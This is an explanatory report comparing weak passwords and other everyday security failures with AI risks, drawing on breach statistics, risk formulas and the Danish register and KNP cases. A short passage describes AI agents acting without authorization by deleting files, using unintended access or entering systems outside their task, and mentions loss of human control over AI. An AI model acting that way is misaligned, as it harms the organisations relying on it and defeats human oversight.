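# Comparing the risk from AI systems with the risk from weak passwords and other everyday security failures

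## What is being compared

Vendors, journalists and essayists who write about computer security commonly claim that weak passwords are a greater danger than artificial intelligence (AI). They often make the claim after a break-in that would have been easy to prevent. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, complains of a mismatch between the attention AI gets and its practical effect on businesses. *Think your password is safe?*, an article in The Indian Express, suggests that weak passwords could be the biggest security risk.

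ITPro's *Danish data breach* reports that on 5 October 2026 the Danish government confirmed that hackers had accessed the names, addresses and identification numbers of 8.8 million people in the national population register. Someone who claimed responsibility said the password protecting the data had been "123456". In Tom's Hardware's *Hacker claims ‘123456’ password let them breach the Danish national registry*, Jowi Morales listed several recent attacks in which hackers had reportedly used AI, and added that nobody would need AI against a password like that. Other writers put AI risks first. In *Strong passwords can’t save you from AI, infostealers and the Telegram Underground*, published by the security vendor Check Point, Conco (2026) ranks employees who paste company secrets into AI tools ahead of password reuse.

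Ranking weak passwords above AI systems as a risk can mean at least three things: that passwords cause more incidents, that they cause more expected loss (the average loss per year), or that they deserve attention first. These readings can give different rankings, as an invented example shows. Each year, intruders get into 40 of a company's accounts through weak passwords, at a cost of $5,000 each, or $200,000 in all. The company also runs an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools and little human direction) that can write to the customer database. The agent has never wrecked the database, but there is a 1 in 20 chance each year that it will, at a cost of $10 million. Passwords cause more incidents, with 40 a year against none so far for the agent, but the agent has the larger expected loss, at $500,000 a year. The agent also deserves attention first if the next $50,000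 could either prevent four password intrusions, saving $20,000, or halve the chance of a wrecked database, reducing expected loss by $250,000. Different numbers could change the order, and it may be reasonable to address a small risk with a cheap remedy before a larger one that nobody can reduce cheaply.

In practice, writers shift between these readings. Within a few sentences, Splunk uses a survey of the attacks that firms had experienced to infer how much risk AI brings them and to conclude that their priorities are out of balance. The survey answers do not support these inferences. The most common answer was "data breach", an outcome that could result from a guessed password or from a phishing message written by an AI system.

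### Threat, vulnerability, risk and expected loss

These risks are hard to compare partly because "risk" and "threat" have no single agreed meaning. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis once appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years the committee gave up and asked each author to explain their own usage. In security, the definitions of "threat" in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) include both a potential cause of an unwanted incident and the likelihood of a harmful event.

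Here a threat is a person, group or system that can cause harm, together with what it can do. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can use, such as a guessable password or a program without its latest security fix. For risk the standard starting point is Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each set of answers is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *l* and a damage *x*, and the risk is the complete set of them:

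R = {(sᵢ, lᵢ, xᵢ)}, for every important scenario i.

Kaplan stressed that risk in this sense is not a number. The damage may have several components, such as injuries, money and reputation, and nobody has to add them up. The likelihood is a frequency that an analyst can count when events repeat, and a degree of confidence for a one-off undertaking, such as Kaplan's example of a mission to Mars. If events could in principle repeat but the data are missing, the analyst gives a probability curve over the possible frequencies. A table that lists password break-ins at a large company, which can be counted, beside a catastrophe that has never happened therefore mixes an observed rate with a judgement.

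Expected loss reduces the whole set to one figure. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives the usual rule for one scenario, probability per year times damage in money. Summed over the scenarios this becomes

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … ,

with a yearly frequency in place of the probability where an event can happen several times a year. The gain is that any two risks become comparable. The price, as Fischbeck (2015) points out, is that a rare event with high consequences comes out equal to a common one with modest consequences. Forty break-ins at $5,000 have the same expected loss as a 1 in 50 chance of losing $10 million, though a firm can pay for the break-ins out of its budget and the $10 million might close it.

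The statement "passwords are worse than AI" leaves out the scenarios and their likelihoods. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes this as the typical result of a qualitative assessment, which gives only an adjective or a "bigger than".

The comparison also pairs two different kinds of thing. A weak password is a vulnerability, which does no harm until a threat exploits it. AI can be a tool that lets an attacker do more. It can also be a threat itself, when an agent breaks into a system or deletes data. Or it can be the system under attack, with vulnerabilities of its own, as when an intruder uses an employee's stolen login to take over a company's AI assistant. In an example from Kaplan and Garrick, as Zimmerman retells it, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it depends on how one travels. Asking whether passwords or AI is the greater danger partly means comparing a hazard with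 a weakness, like comparing the ocean with a leak in the boat.

A formula from AI risk research illustrates the same point with numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. If ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $20,000 in damage (again invented figures), the yearly loss is $200,000. If AI tools double the attempts, the loss rises to $400,000. If the victims then improve their logins so that only 1% of attempts succeed, it falls to $80,000, even with the AI tools still in use. AI affects the number of attempts, and password security affects how many succeed. The added $200,000 would disappear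 without the AI tools, but the same tools would have added only $40,000 if the better logins had been in place from the start. Attributing the $200,000 to one cause alone is therefore a choice that the formula does not require.

### How attackers get past a password

"Weak password" usually refers to several bad habits: choosing a guessable password, reusing a password on several sites, keeping a manufacturer's default, sharing a login, and not using multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Attackers exploit these habits in different ways, and a stronger password stops only some of these attacks.

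The simplest attack is online guessing, in which an attacker enters possible passwords into the real login page, by hand or with software. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a set of rules for login systems, limits this by allowing at most 100 consecutive wrong attempts on an account before the site must disable the password. That is enough to protect a random password but not "123456". TechCentral.ie's *None shall pass. Oh, go on then* reports that "123456" has topped the list of common passwords from NordPass, a password-manager company, in seven of eight years. But the limit applies to each account separately, so an attacker with ten thousand usernames can try "123456" once on each without reaching it. For this reason NIST also requires sites to refuse passwords that appear on a list of common or already leaked ones.

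An attacker doesn't even have to guess a default password. *The World's Biggest Hacking Target is Still "123456"*, an October 2026 essay from Silicon Prairies, gives a short history of such passwords. In 1983 a seventeen-year-old member of the 414s, a group of Wisconsin teenagers who had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told a House subcommittee that default passwords were probably the easiest way into a computer. About two decades later, the British hacker Gary McKinnon ran an automated search of 73,000 US government machines and found administrators' accounts whose password was still "password". Concern about automated guessing is just as old and did not begin with AI, since federal guidelines warned of it in 1980.

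Reusing passwords exposes people to credential stuffing, in which an attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one site and uses software to try them on hundreds of others. A strong password doesn't help if it is reused, because the attacker already has it. Mint's *How can we still be making these 10 cybersecurity mistakes?* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 60% of people said they reuse or slightly modify an old password when short of time. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Mint that reuse is the most common way people lose control of their accounts. Sharing a password creates a similar risk, because the login is then only as safe as the most careless person who knows it. *5 password habits that put you at risk* (2025) warns against sharing passwords even with a spouse.

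Offline cracking begins when an attacker steals a site's password file. A well-run site stores only hashes of the passwords, which are the outputs of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker with the file has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare it in the same way. The site's limit on login attempts does not apply, because the attacker does this on their own machines, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) put the speed at many billions of hashes a second. Eight random lower-case letters allow about 2.1 × 10¹¹ combinations, and an attacker making ten billion guesses a second can try them all in 21 seconds. At that speed, trying every combination of fifteen such letters, the minimum length NIST now sets for logins without a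 second factor, would take more than 5,000 years.

Sites can make stolen hashes harder to crack by adding a salt, a random value, to each password before hashing it. Two users with the same password then have different hashes, and nobody can prepare a table of answers in advance. Sites can also use a deliberately slow hash function. If each guess takes 100,000 times as long, the 21 seconds become 24 days. ITWeb's *We need to talk about passwords* reports that in June 2026 attackers cracked the administrator passwords of about 75,000 Fortinet firewalls, roughly half of those that faced the internet. Fortinet had at first stored the passwords with a fast hash, SHA-256. It had since moved to a slower one, but the change took effect on a device only when an administrator next logged in, and most never did. ITWeb adds that strings of 20 characters were as vulnerable as "password123". That is true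 once an attacker has the password in readable form, but hard to believe of a random 20-character string that the attacker must first recover from its hash. Most people do not choose random strings, though. ITWeb also cites the security company Kaspersky, which examined 231 million leaked passwords and found that 68% could be cracked within a day.

In phishing, the victim gives the attacker the password, typically by entering it on a copy of a familiar login page. An infostealer is malware that takes passwords from the victim's own computer. Infostealers are cheap to rent, at about $100 to $1,024 a month according to Conco. NIST states that phishing and keystroke logging work as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones.

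The main defence against a stolen password is MFA, but some forms are much stronger than others. If the user has to type in a code, a fake site can ask for it and immediately pass it to the real site. If the user approves logins on a phone, an attacker can send repeated requests until the user gives in and approves one. Of the common methods, NIST considers only cryptographic logins resistant to phishing. The best-known kind, the passkey, uses a secret tied to one site's domain name, so the user can't give it away on a look-alike domain. Malware can still copy the session cookie, which a site uses to recognise a browser after login, and anyone with a working copy may not need the password or the second factor. In the survey that Mint reports, only 57% of the people who had heard of MFA used it regularly in 2026.

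A break-in with a valid login is therefore weak evidence of a weak password. Such break-ins are called credential abuse, which covers guessed, stolen, bought and default logins. The Danish case is hard to assign to just one of these types. According to the hacker, as relayed in Cybernews' *World's worst password “123456” linked to breach of 8.8M Danes*, the intrusion began with a former employee's leaked password, and at least three accounts at a small IT firm, Pays ApS, reportedly used "123456". If so, the password was easy to guess, used on several accounts and leaked, and it protected an account that should have been closed. NDTV Profit's *'123456' Password Linked To Data Breach Exposing 8.8 Million Danish ID Numbers* reports that the authorities have not confirmed all of these details.

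The Danish breach also involved excessive access and missing monitoring. Pays ApS had two employees and the right to search a register of some 11 million people. The attacker ran 14 million automated searches in ten days, according to TechRadar's *'123456' password was the only thing standing between hacker and data*, and the breach came to light through an unusually large invoice. Excessive access and missing monitoring belong to the same class of everyday failures as poor passwords. So do wrong settings, such as a database that anyone on the internet can open, and unpatched software, for which a fix exists that the owner has not installed. The standard advice covers the whole class. Center for Internet Security's *Even in the AI Era, Basic Cyber Hygiene Is Still Key* (2026), for example, lists patching and access management alongside MFA. People who say "passwords" in this debate often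 mean the whole class. The distinction matters because even a perfect password does not fix an unpatched server, and software flaws have now overtaken stolen logins as a way in, according to figures from Verizon's yearly breach report cited in SecuritySenses' *Are you still ignoring the basics?* (2026).

### Four meanings of "AI"

The term "AI risk" is even looser than "everyday security failures." It covers at least four dangers that have little in common beyond the technology.

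Attackers can use AI to write convincing phishing messages, find flaws in software or carry out steps of a break-in. Adrian Podkaminer, a security chief quoted by IoT Insider, says AI has not changed password cracking much but makes it more efficient to steal passwords through deception. AI's ability to find software flaws became widely known with Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. *Your passwords are probably useless*, in The Straits Times, treats Mythos as a reason to be stricter about passwords and updates, not as a concern that competes with them.

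Data can leak through AI tools without an attacker. Conco cites Check Point's finding that in March 2026 one in 28 prompts from company networks carried a high risk of exposing sensitive data. This figure measures exposure at best, because a risky prompt may not lead to a loss and Check Point sells protection against such leaks.

AI agents can act without authorization, for example by deleting files, using access that nobody meant them to use, or entering systems outside their task. The risk grows as companies let agents do more. In *World Password Day highlights growing risks as weak logins fuel cyber attacks* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Mohammed Aboul-Magd of SandboxAQ, which sells AI and security software, says an agent can now review a contract, place an order and update a financial record with no person involved, under access rules that companies set once and rarely review.

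The last danger is a large-scale loss of human control over AI, in which people can no longer correct or stop systems whose actions affect whole societies. Murray and colleagues treat it as a separate risk domain from cyber offence. They also acknowledge that there is little data on the harm AI has actually caused, which makes any numerical model of these dangers hard to check.

Most comparisons with passwords are about attacks that use AI. Tom's Hardware, for example, contrasts hackers who need AI with hackers who do not. Conco means leaks through AI tools, so it only appears to disagree with Tom's Hardware. A guessed password can be the easier way in while careless prompts are the larger problem inside the office. Splunk complains about AI as a topic of conversation, which does not exactly fit any of the four senses. Loss of control hardly appears. The Silicon Prairies essay comes closest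 because it mentions p(doom), the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, but it describes malicious AI swarms descending on the internet, an attack that better logins might limit. The claim that passwords are the bigger danger therefore does not address worries about loss of control.

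## How often passwords figure in recorded breaches

The most widely quoted count of how intruders get into organisations is the Data Breach Investigations Report, which the US telecoms company Verizon has published 19 times. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), attackers began 13% of breaches with credential abuse, down from 22% a year earlier, and abused a login at some point in 39%. Passwords can therefore seem a smaller or larger problem depending on which figure is quoted. Both figures cover stolen passwords as well as weak ones, and both are shares of recorded breaches, not the chance that a particular company will suffer such a breach.

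### How Verizon collects its cases

The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Verizon classes over 22,000 of them as breaches, meaning that data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorized. An attack that only knocks a website offline is an incident but not a breach. The records come from Verizon's own investigations, public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers. Verizon uses a shared vocabulary to describe who acted in each case, what they did, what they attacked and what harm followed.

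Verizon's dataset is a convenience sample, because Verizon has no way to draw cases at random from all the breaches in the world. The sample is so large that the random error is at most 0.9 percentage points either way for breaches as a whole, but a large sample does not correct for bias in which cases are included. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the dataset, and classified ones less likely. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's data and demand payment, appears in 48% of the breaches, and Verizon acknowledges that such common and visible attacks may be over-represented. Ransomware gangs advertise their victims, and some of the victims they list are recycled from older attacks or invented.

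The mix of cases also changes from year to year. Contributors join and leave, and for the 2026 edition Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. If one gang uses the same software flaw against hundreds of companies, that campaign can add hundreds of similar breaches to the data. Some of the difference between two editions may therefore come from changes in data collection rather than in what attackers do.

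Verizon leaves out attacks on individuals unless it can tie them to a loss at an organisation, so it does not count the loss of a private email account through a reused password. Eva Galperin's remark about password reuse therefore concerns losses that Verizon mostly does not measure.

### Why 13%, 16%, 36% and 39% can all be right

Verizon's figures for the initial access vector (how an attacker first got in) cover about 20,000 breaches, excluding those caused by mistakes or by insiders who misused their access. Verizon classifies each breach by the attacker's earliest action that it can establish. That action was the exploitation of a software flaw in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and phishing in 16%, about the same as before. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes this as the first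 time in 19 years of reports that software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials.

Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon's decision in 2026 to add pretexting to its list of entry vectors. In pretexting, an attacker deceives the victim with a made-up story in a live exchange, often by phone. If a caller poses as an employee, persuades the help desk to reset a password, and logs in with the new one, the first action can now be recorded as pretexting instead of credential abuse. Verizon calculates that credential abuse would have stood at 16% without the new category, so relabelling accounts for three of the nine points by which it fell. The other six reflect some combination of changes in the attacks and in the mix of cases.

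The 39% figure counts credential abuse at any stage of a breach. An intruder who gets in through an unpatched firewall will often extract an administrator's password from a computer inside the network and use it to reach the file servers. That breach counts toward both the 31% that began with a software flaw and the 39% that involved credential abuse. The 36% figure covers one action, the use of stolen credentials, and for this figure Verizon does not exclude breaches caused by errors and insiders.

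In that same count, attackers exploited a software flaw in 32% of breaches, almost exactly the share in which a flaw was the way in. Logins were the way in for only 13% of breaches, but the figure rises to 39% when later stages are included. Although the bases for these percentages differ slightly, attackers appear to use software flaws mainly to enter, and logins both to enter and to move around afterwards. A company that only patched its software or only secured its logins would therefore still be exposed.

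One breach can involve several actions, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Hacking figured in 64% of breaches, malware in 63% and deceiving people in 21%, for a total of 148%. Verizon gives the example of five breaches in which the attacker each time phished someone, installed a program that records keystrokes, and used the stolen login. Each of the three actions has a share of 100%, so the total is 300%.

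A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer cases. If attackers got in with a login in 220 of 1,000 breaches one year and in 260 of 2,000 the next, the share drops from 22% to 13% while the number of cases rises by 18%. With that drop in share, the number of cases falls only if total breaches grow by less than 69%, since 22/13 is about 1.69. Verizon recorded many more breaches than in any earlier edition, but partly because it had more contributors and better tools for collecting data. Its counts are therefore not enough to determine whether break-ins through logins became rarer overall.

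### From a share of breaches to a yearly risk

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating a share of breaches as a probability. Ransomware was present in 48% of breaches, but this does not mean that a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack. The figure leaves out attacks that failed, breaches that nobody has discovered, and cases that never reached any of Verizon's contributors.

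To turn a share into a yearly risk, one has to multiply it by the chance of any breach at all:

P(breach that starts with a login) = P(breach) × P(starts with a login, given a breach).

Suppose that 4% of firms have a breach in a given year. This figure is invented, and it has to refer to the same kind of breach as the shares it is multiplied by. A firm's yearly chance of a breach that starts with a login is then 0.04 × 0.13 = 0.52%, and its chance of one that involves a login at any point is 0.04 × 0.39 = 1.56%. Out of 10,000 firms, 400 have a breach. The intruder starts with a login at 52 of them and uses one at some point at 156. The 156 include the 52, so the two numbers should not be added. By the same method, 124 firms have a breach that starts with a software flaw.

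These results depend heavily on the 4% breach rate. With a breach rate of 1%, the chance of a breach that starts with a login falls to 0.13%, and with a rate of 10% it rises to 1.3%. Verizon's data cannot narrow this tenfold range because Verizon does not count firms that had no incidents. Individual firms also differ from the average. Martin-Vegue advises a company to start with the share for its industry, size and region, then adjust it based on its past incidents, what hired testers manage to break into, and whether it lacks the protections that were missing in recorded breaches.

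Estimating how much a weak password adds to a firm's risk requires the same missing information. If 40 of the 52 breached firms in the example had guessable passwords, the added risk depends on how common such passwords are among all 10,000 firms. If 5,000 firms have them, the breach rate is 0.8% for those firms (40 in 5,000) and 0.24% for the rest (12 in 5,000). If 7,700 have them, the rate is about 0.52% in both groups, and guessable passwords make no visible difference. To tell these situations apart, someone has to check the passwords of firms that had no breach.

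### How other datasets count

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes a comparable count each year. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 and breaks down how attackers got in, as shares of the cases where investigators could identify the method. Its categories are close enough to Verizon's to compare, though they don't match exactly.

| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
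|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Abused or stolen login | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Live deception (Verizon: pretexting; Mandiant: voice phishing) | 6% | 11% |

The two companies report similar shares of breaches that began with software flaws, and both recorded a fall in the share that began with stolen logins, which Mandiant put at 16% in 2024. Exploits ranked first in Mandiant's data for the sixth year in a row in 2025, but they overtook stolen logins in Verizon's data only in its latest report. This is probably because Mandiant covers targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated, whereas Verizon combines such cases with insurance claims, police files and public disclosures, which include more ordinary crime.

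Mandiant's 9% also depends on what its investigators can see. They typically label a case "stolen credentials" when the earliest sign of an intruder is a login with a valid password, even if they don't know how the intruder got it. If someone phished an employee on a private phone and left no trace on the company's systems, the case can end up under this label. Other categories also include cases that involved a login. Voice phishing includes calls that persuade a help desk to reset a password. In another 10% of investigations, the intruder took over access that an earlier intruder had gained, possibly through a login.

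Sometimes no evidence remains of how intruders got in. Kutscher (2026), in the online summary of *M-Trends 2026*, describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days, a standard period, can no longer find out how they entered. Such cases are left out of the percentages, and nobody knows whether intruders used logins more or less often in them than in the cases that are counted.

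Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 16% of Mandiant's cloud cases and through software flaws in 6%, although software flaws were the more common way in across all its cases. One likely reason is that the cloud provider maintains most of the software, while the customer is usually responsible for who can log in and what they may do. The ranking of passwords against software flaws therefore depends on what sort of system a company runs, even within one dataset and one year.

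Figures from Microsoft and the British government look very different from Verizon's because neither is a share of successful breaches. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025 put password attacks, mostly mass guessing, at more than 97% of the attacks on user identities that the company observed. That figure counts failed guesses as well as successful ones, and it excludes attacks that don't target identities, such as those on unpatched software. The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey covers organisations' past year and includes those that had no incidents, which are missing from Verizon's data. In the 2025 edition, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, and 85% of those reported phishing, but the 43% can include a business that received a fraudulent email and deleted it. Multiplying the 43% by Verizon's 13% would not give a meaningful yearly chance, because the 13%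 applies only to attacks that got in and exposed data. The result would be 5.6%, more than ten times that of the worked example.

### The claim that passwords are behind 80% of breaches

Articles about password security often state that 80% of breaches involve weak or stolen passwords. This figure probably comes from the 2017 edition of Verizon's report, which found that such passwords were involved in 81% of *hacking-related* breaches. Verizon uses "hacking" to mean getting around a system's technical protections, which excludes an employee mailing a file to the wrong address or selling data they were entitled to see. Hacking figured in 62% of breaches in 2017, so weak or stolen passwords were involved in about half of all breaches (0.81 × 0.62 ≈ 0.50). The 2020 edition gave a similar figure of over 80%, again only for hacking, but it covered guessed, lost or stolen credentials.

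Later articles repeated the 80% figure without the words "hacking-related", so a figure equal to half of all breaches was reported as four fifths of them. The figure is also out of date for hacking-related breaches. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, 64% of breaches involved hacking and 36% involved the use of stolen credentials, so roughly 56% of the hacking cases involved stolen credentials. This estimate is rough because Verizon calculated the two shares from slightly different sets of breaches, and including successful password guessing would raise it somewhat. It is still well below 80%, and the closest current figure for all breaches is 36% or 39%.

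The claim is even less reliable as evidence about *weak* passwords, because the 2017 figure counted stolen and weak passwords together. The figure would have been the same if all of those passwords had been long and random but stolen.

### How many of the passwords were weak

The newer data doesn't give separate figures for weak and stolen passwords either. Verizon's "credential abuse" category includes both. Mandiant separates stolen credentials from brute force, the automated guessing of passwords, but brute force was too rare in its cases for a separate figure. It is part of a remaining 13% that also covers at least four other ways in, such as tampering with a software supplier's product. Guessing was therefore the first step in well under 13% of the cases with a known entry point. This is the closest these datasets come to measuring weak passwords, and it covers only the kind of organisation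 that calls in Mandiant.

Investigators often cannot tell a guessed password from a stolen one. Mandiant describes a ransomware group, UNC6276, that got in through companies' remote-access systems with logins that were "either stolen or brute-forced". A long run of failed attempts before a successful one suggests guessing, but someone who gets in by trying "123456" first leaves the same log entry as someone who bought the password.

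Mandiant lists the sources of stolen logins as infostealers, accidentally exposed databases and program code, and criminal forums. A strong password does little against any of these. Attackers took credentials in 28% of the breaches in Verizon's dataset, so a break-in through a software flaw at one company can supply the login for a break-in at another, and the second is then recorded as credential abuse.

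Verizon tried to measure the supply of stolen logins to ransomware gangs by matching the gangs' victims against leaks of logins. About 73% of the victims had a leak or an infostealer infection within the year, and for half of those, at least one came in the 95 days before the gang named them publicly. The timing is consistent with thieves selling logins to the gangs. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison group, because a company with thousands of employees may well have a login leaked in any three-month period, whether or not a gang attacks it.

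The data do show that bad passwords are common and that companies are slow to fix them. Outside suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings of poor password practice or excessive access in their cloud systems, though the sample was only 354. Verizon also found between 45,000 and 50,000 obsolete wireless modems with a management page open to the internet. Mining companies and utilities often leave such modems with a default password or a known software flaw. These findings are about vulnerabilities, and the scan cannot show how many of the modems anyone has broken into through the password.

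### KNP

British writers most often illustrate the harm a single weak password can do with the case of KNP, the Northamptonshire haulier behind the 158-year-old firm Knights of Old. Ransomware locked its systems in 2023, the company collapsed, and about 700 people lost their jobs. ITPro's *Hackers breached a 158 year old company by guessing an employee password* states as fact that a gang called Akira got in by guessing an employee's password, and refers to an episode of the BBC's *Panorama* in which KNP's director, Paul Abbott, spoke about the attack. But Tom's Hardware's *158 year old company forced to close after ransomware attack* adds "it is thought", and Total Security's *Hackers exploit weak password to destroy 160 year old company* presents the guess as what Abbott believes most likely happened. Abbott was in a good position to know, but his belief is weaker evidence than a forensic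 finding, and the headlines treat it as if it were one.

The size of the ransom is also uncertain. According to Total Security, the gang didn't name a price in its note, and the often-repeated figure of £5 million is an estimate by a firm that specialises in ransom negotiations. A ransom that large would be far from typical. The median of the 2025 payments that Verizon could trace was $139,875, and 69% of victims paid nothing.

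Even if the gang did get in by guessing a password, that explains the break-in better than it explains the company's collapse. In App Developer Magazine's *KNP ransomware attack*, Abbott says that KNP could not operate or get at its data, and that it was trying to secure new financing when the attack came. A company with working backups or a settled loan might have survived the same break-in. PC Gamer's *A single guessed password has led to a cyberattack* describes KNP as fully insured, with security practices that were up to code, so neither insurance nor ordinary compliance was enough to save it. A table of entry vectors counts a case like this once, the same as a stolen login that disrupts a firm for an afternoon.

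### The Danish population register

The breach of Denmark's population register, which exposed 8.8 million people's records, happened in September 2026, too late for Verizon's latest edition. Help Net Security's *Data breach at Denmark’s population register exposes 8.8 million people* (2026) gives the official timeline. The register's administrators learned of irregular activity on the evening of 2 October, worked out its extent over the weekend, and told the data protection authority on 4 October, a day before the ministry made it public. The intruder made only the kinds of searches that private companies are allowed to make, and reached about 80% of the register's records, but not those of people who had registered for name and address protection.

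Most of the evidence about the password comes from the person who claimed responsibility and from the Danish newspaper Politiken. The claimant gave Politiken a file of identification numbers, and an outside researcher, Emil Hørning, helped confirm that it was genuine. Hørning also called the account of the break-in credible, according to TechRadar. This is good evidence that the claimant had the data, but somewhat weaker evidence about how they got it. Realtid's *Lösenordet ”123456” orsakar Danmarks största dataläcka någonsin* (2026) reports that Pays ApS, the company whose access the intruder used, has confirmed the misuse, but that its owner did not answer Politiken's questions about its security. Mediafax's *Parola „123456”. Cum au ajuns pe mâna hackerilor datele a 8,8 milioane* (2026) reports that the authorities had not established "123456" as the direct cause.

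The weak password may also have contributed less than it seems, because the claimant described the login as leaked. RMF24's *Haker wpisał hasło „123456” i pobrał dane milionów obywateli* cites a report by the Danish broadcaster DR that access to the register had already leaked the year before and was available online. If the intruder got the password that way, a long random one would have leaked too. The account also had no second login factor. Verizon would classify the case as credential abuse and could also count it among the 48% of breaches that involve a third party.

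The harm is hard to measure in money. By 7 October more than 970,000 Danes had blocked credit in their name, up from just under 250,000 a week earlier, according to Realtid. Laila Reenberg, the head of Denmark's civil protection agency, said that an identification number could no longer serve as proof of identity, and pharmacies tightened their checks before handing out medicine. The register's administrators wrote to all 1,039 companies with access to remind them of their duty to monitor how employees use it. Much of the harm therefore falls on people and firms that had no part in choosing the password, and it may continue for years if fraudsters use the data.

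The authorities also changed how they monitor the register after the September intrusion. On 23 November they detected another intruder, who had retrieved the data of 11,000 people, and police arrested an 18-year-old. The Straits Times' *Data leak in Denmark hits 11,000 people, teen arrested* reports that the new monitoring system stopped him. Before anyone checked the bill, the September intruder, who remained unidentified, had taken 800 times as many records.

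## How much AI adds to existing attacks

Criminals stole passwords and sent false invoices long before they had AI, so the total damage from attacks that involve AI overstates what AI adds. If a gang uses a chatbot to write an email that it would otherwise have written by hand, and the victim would have believed either version, the crime counts as AI-assisted but AI added nothing to the loss. Risk researchers therefore estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers made negligible use of AI, and call the change from that baseline uplift. The most detailed estimates suggest that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk from most of the attacks researchers have modelled, though nobody knows by how much. AI seems to help more with deceiving people and exploiting software flaws than with guessing passwords.

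Nobody can directly measure what losses in 2026 would have been without AI. Losses from an earlier year are an imperfect substitute because ransom payments, police operations and the number of exposed systems also change from year to year. Defenders use AI too. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the most advanced AI models make attacks faster, larger and more complex and also strengthen defence, but that the costs may favour attackers. An estimate of how much AI adds to attacks therefore depends on whether defenders respond, and most estimates assume that they do not.

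### The four factors

The yearly loss from one type of attack is the product of the four factors introduced earlier:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The 1,000 attempts lead to 20 successes and a yearly loss of $10 million. With AI, another 50 people can carry out the attack, each attacker makes 12 attempts instead of 10, and 3% of attempts succeed. Now 1,800 attempts lead to 54 successes and a loss of $27 million. The uplift is $17 million as a difference, or 2.7 as a ratio. These invented figures illustrate how modest changes in several factors can nearly triple the total loss.

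It is less obvious how much of the $17 million to attribute to each factor. On its own, the rise in the number of attackers would have added $5 million, the extra attempts $2 million and the better success rate $5 million, which makes $12 million. The other $5 million arises only because the changes happen together: the new attackers also make more attempts, and more of those attempts succeed. Logarithms avoid this leftover, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

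ln 2.7 = ln 1.5 + ln 1.2 + ln 1.5 + ln 1

0.9933 = 0.4055 + 0.1823 + 0.4055 + 0

Dividing each term by the total assigns 41% of the increase to the number of attackers, 18% to the attempts per attacker and 41% to the chance of success. The loss per success did not change, so its share is zero. A factor that fell would have a negative logarithm and so a negative share. The calculation does not show how much of the increase came from AI and how much from the weak logins that attackers may have exploited.

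The loss that AI adds depends on the baseline loss as well as the uplift ratio. An uplift of 2.7 on a baseline of $10 million adds $17 million, while an uplift of 1.1 on a baseline of $1 billion adds $100 million.

### SaferAI's estimates for nine attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put real estimates into this formula. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the study. The researchers modelled nine attacks and estimated the yearly loss from each without AI, with the best AI available at the time, and with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the tests they used.

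| Attack | Attacker | Estimated risk with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and altered invoices | Amateur | Higher (largest ratio) |
| Data theft with bought logins | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Theft of logins for resale | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Flooding a company's site with traffic | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small firm | Criminal group | Higher |
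| Ransomware against a large firm | Criminal group | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | State-backed group | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power company | State-backed group | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Leading state | Lower |

The estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers included only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this proportion can't be applied to all cyberattacks. The estimates were significantly higher still for the hypothetical system that could solve every task.

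The baselines were built from data from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. A specialist then reviewed each one. The data are sparse because attackers publish little, victims often keep quiet, and failed attempts are rarely recorded.

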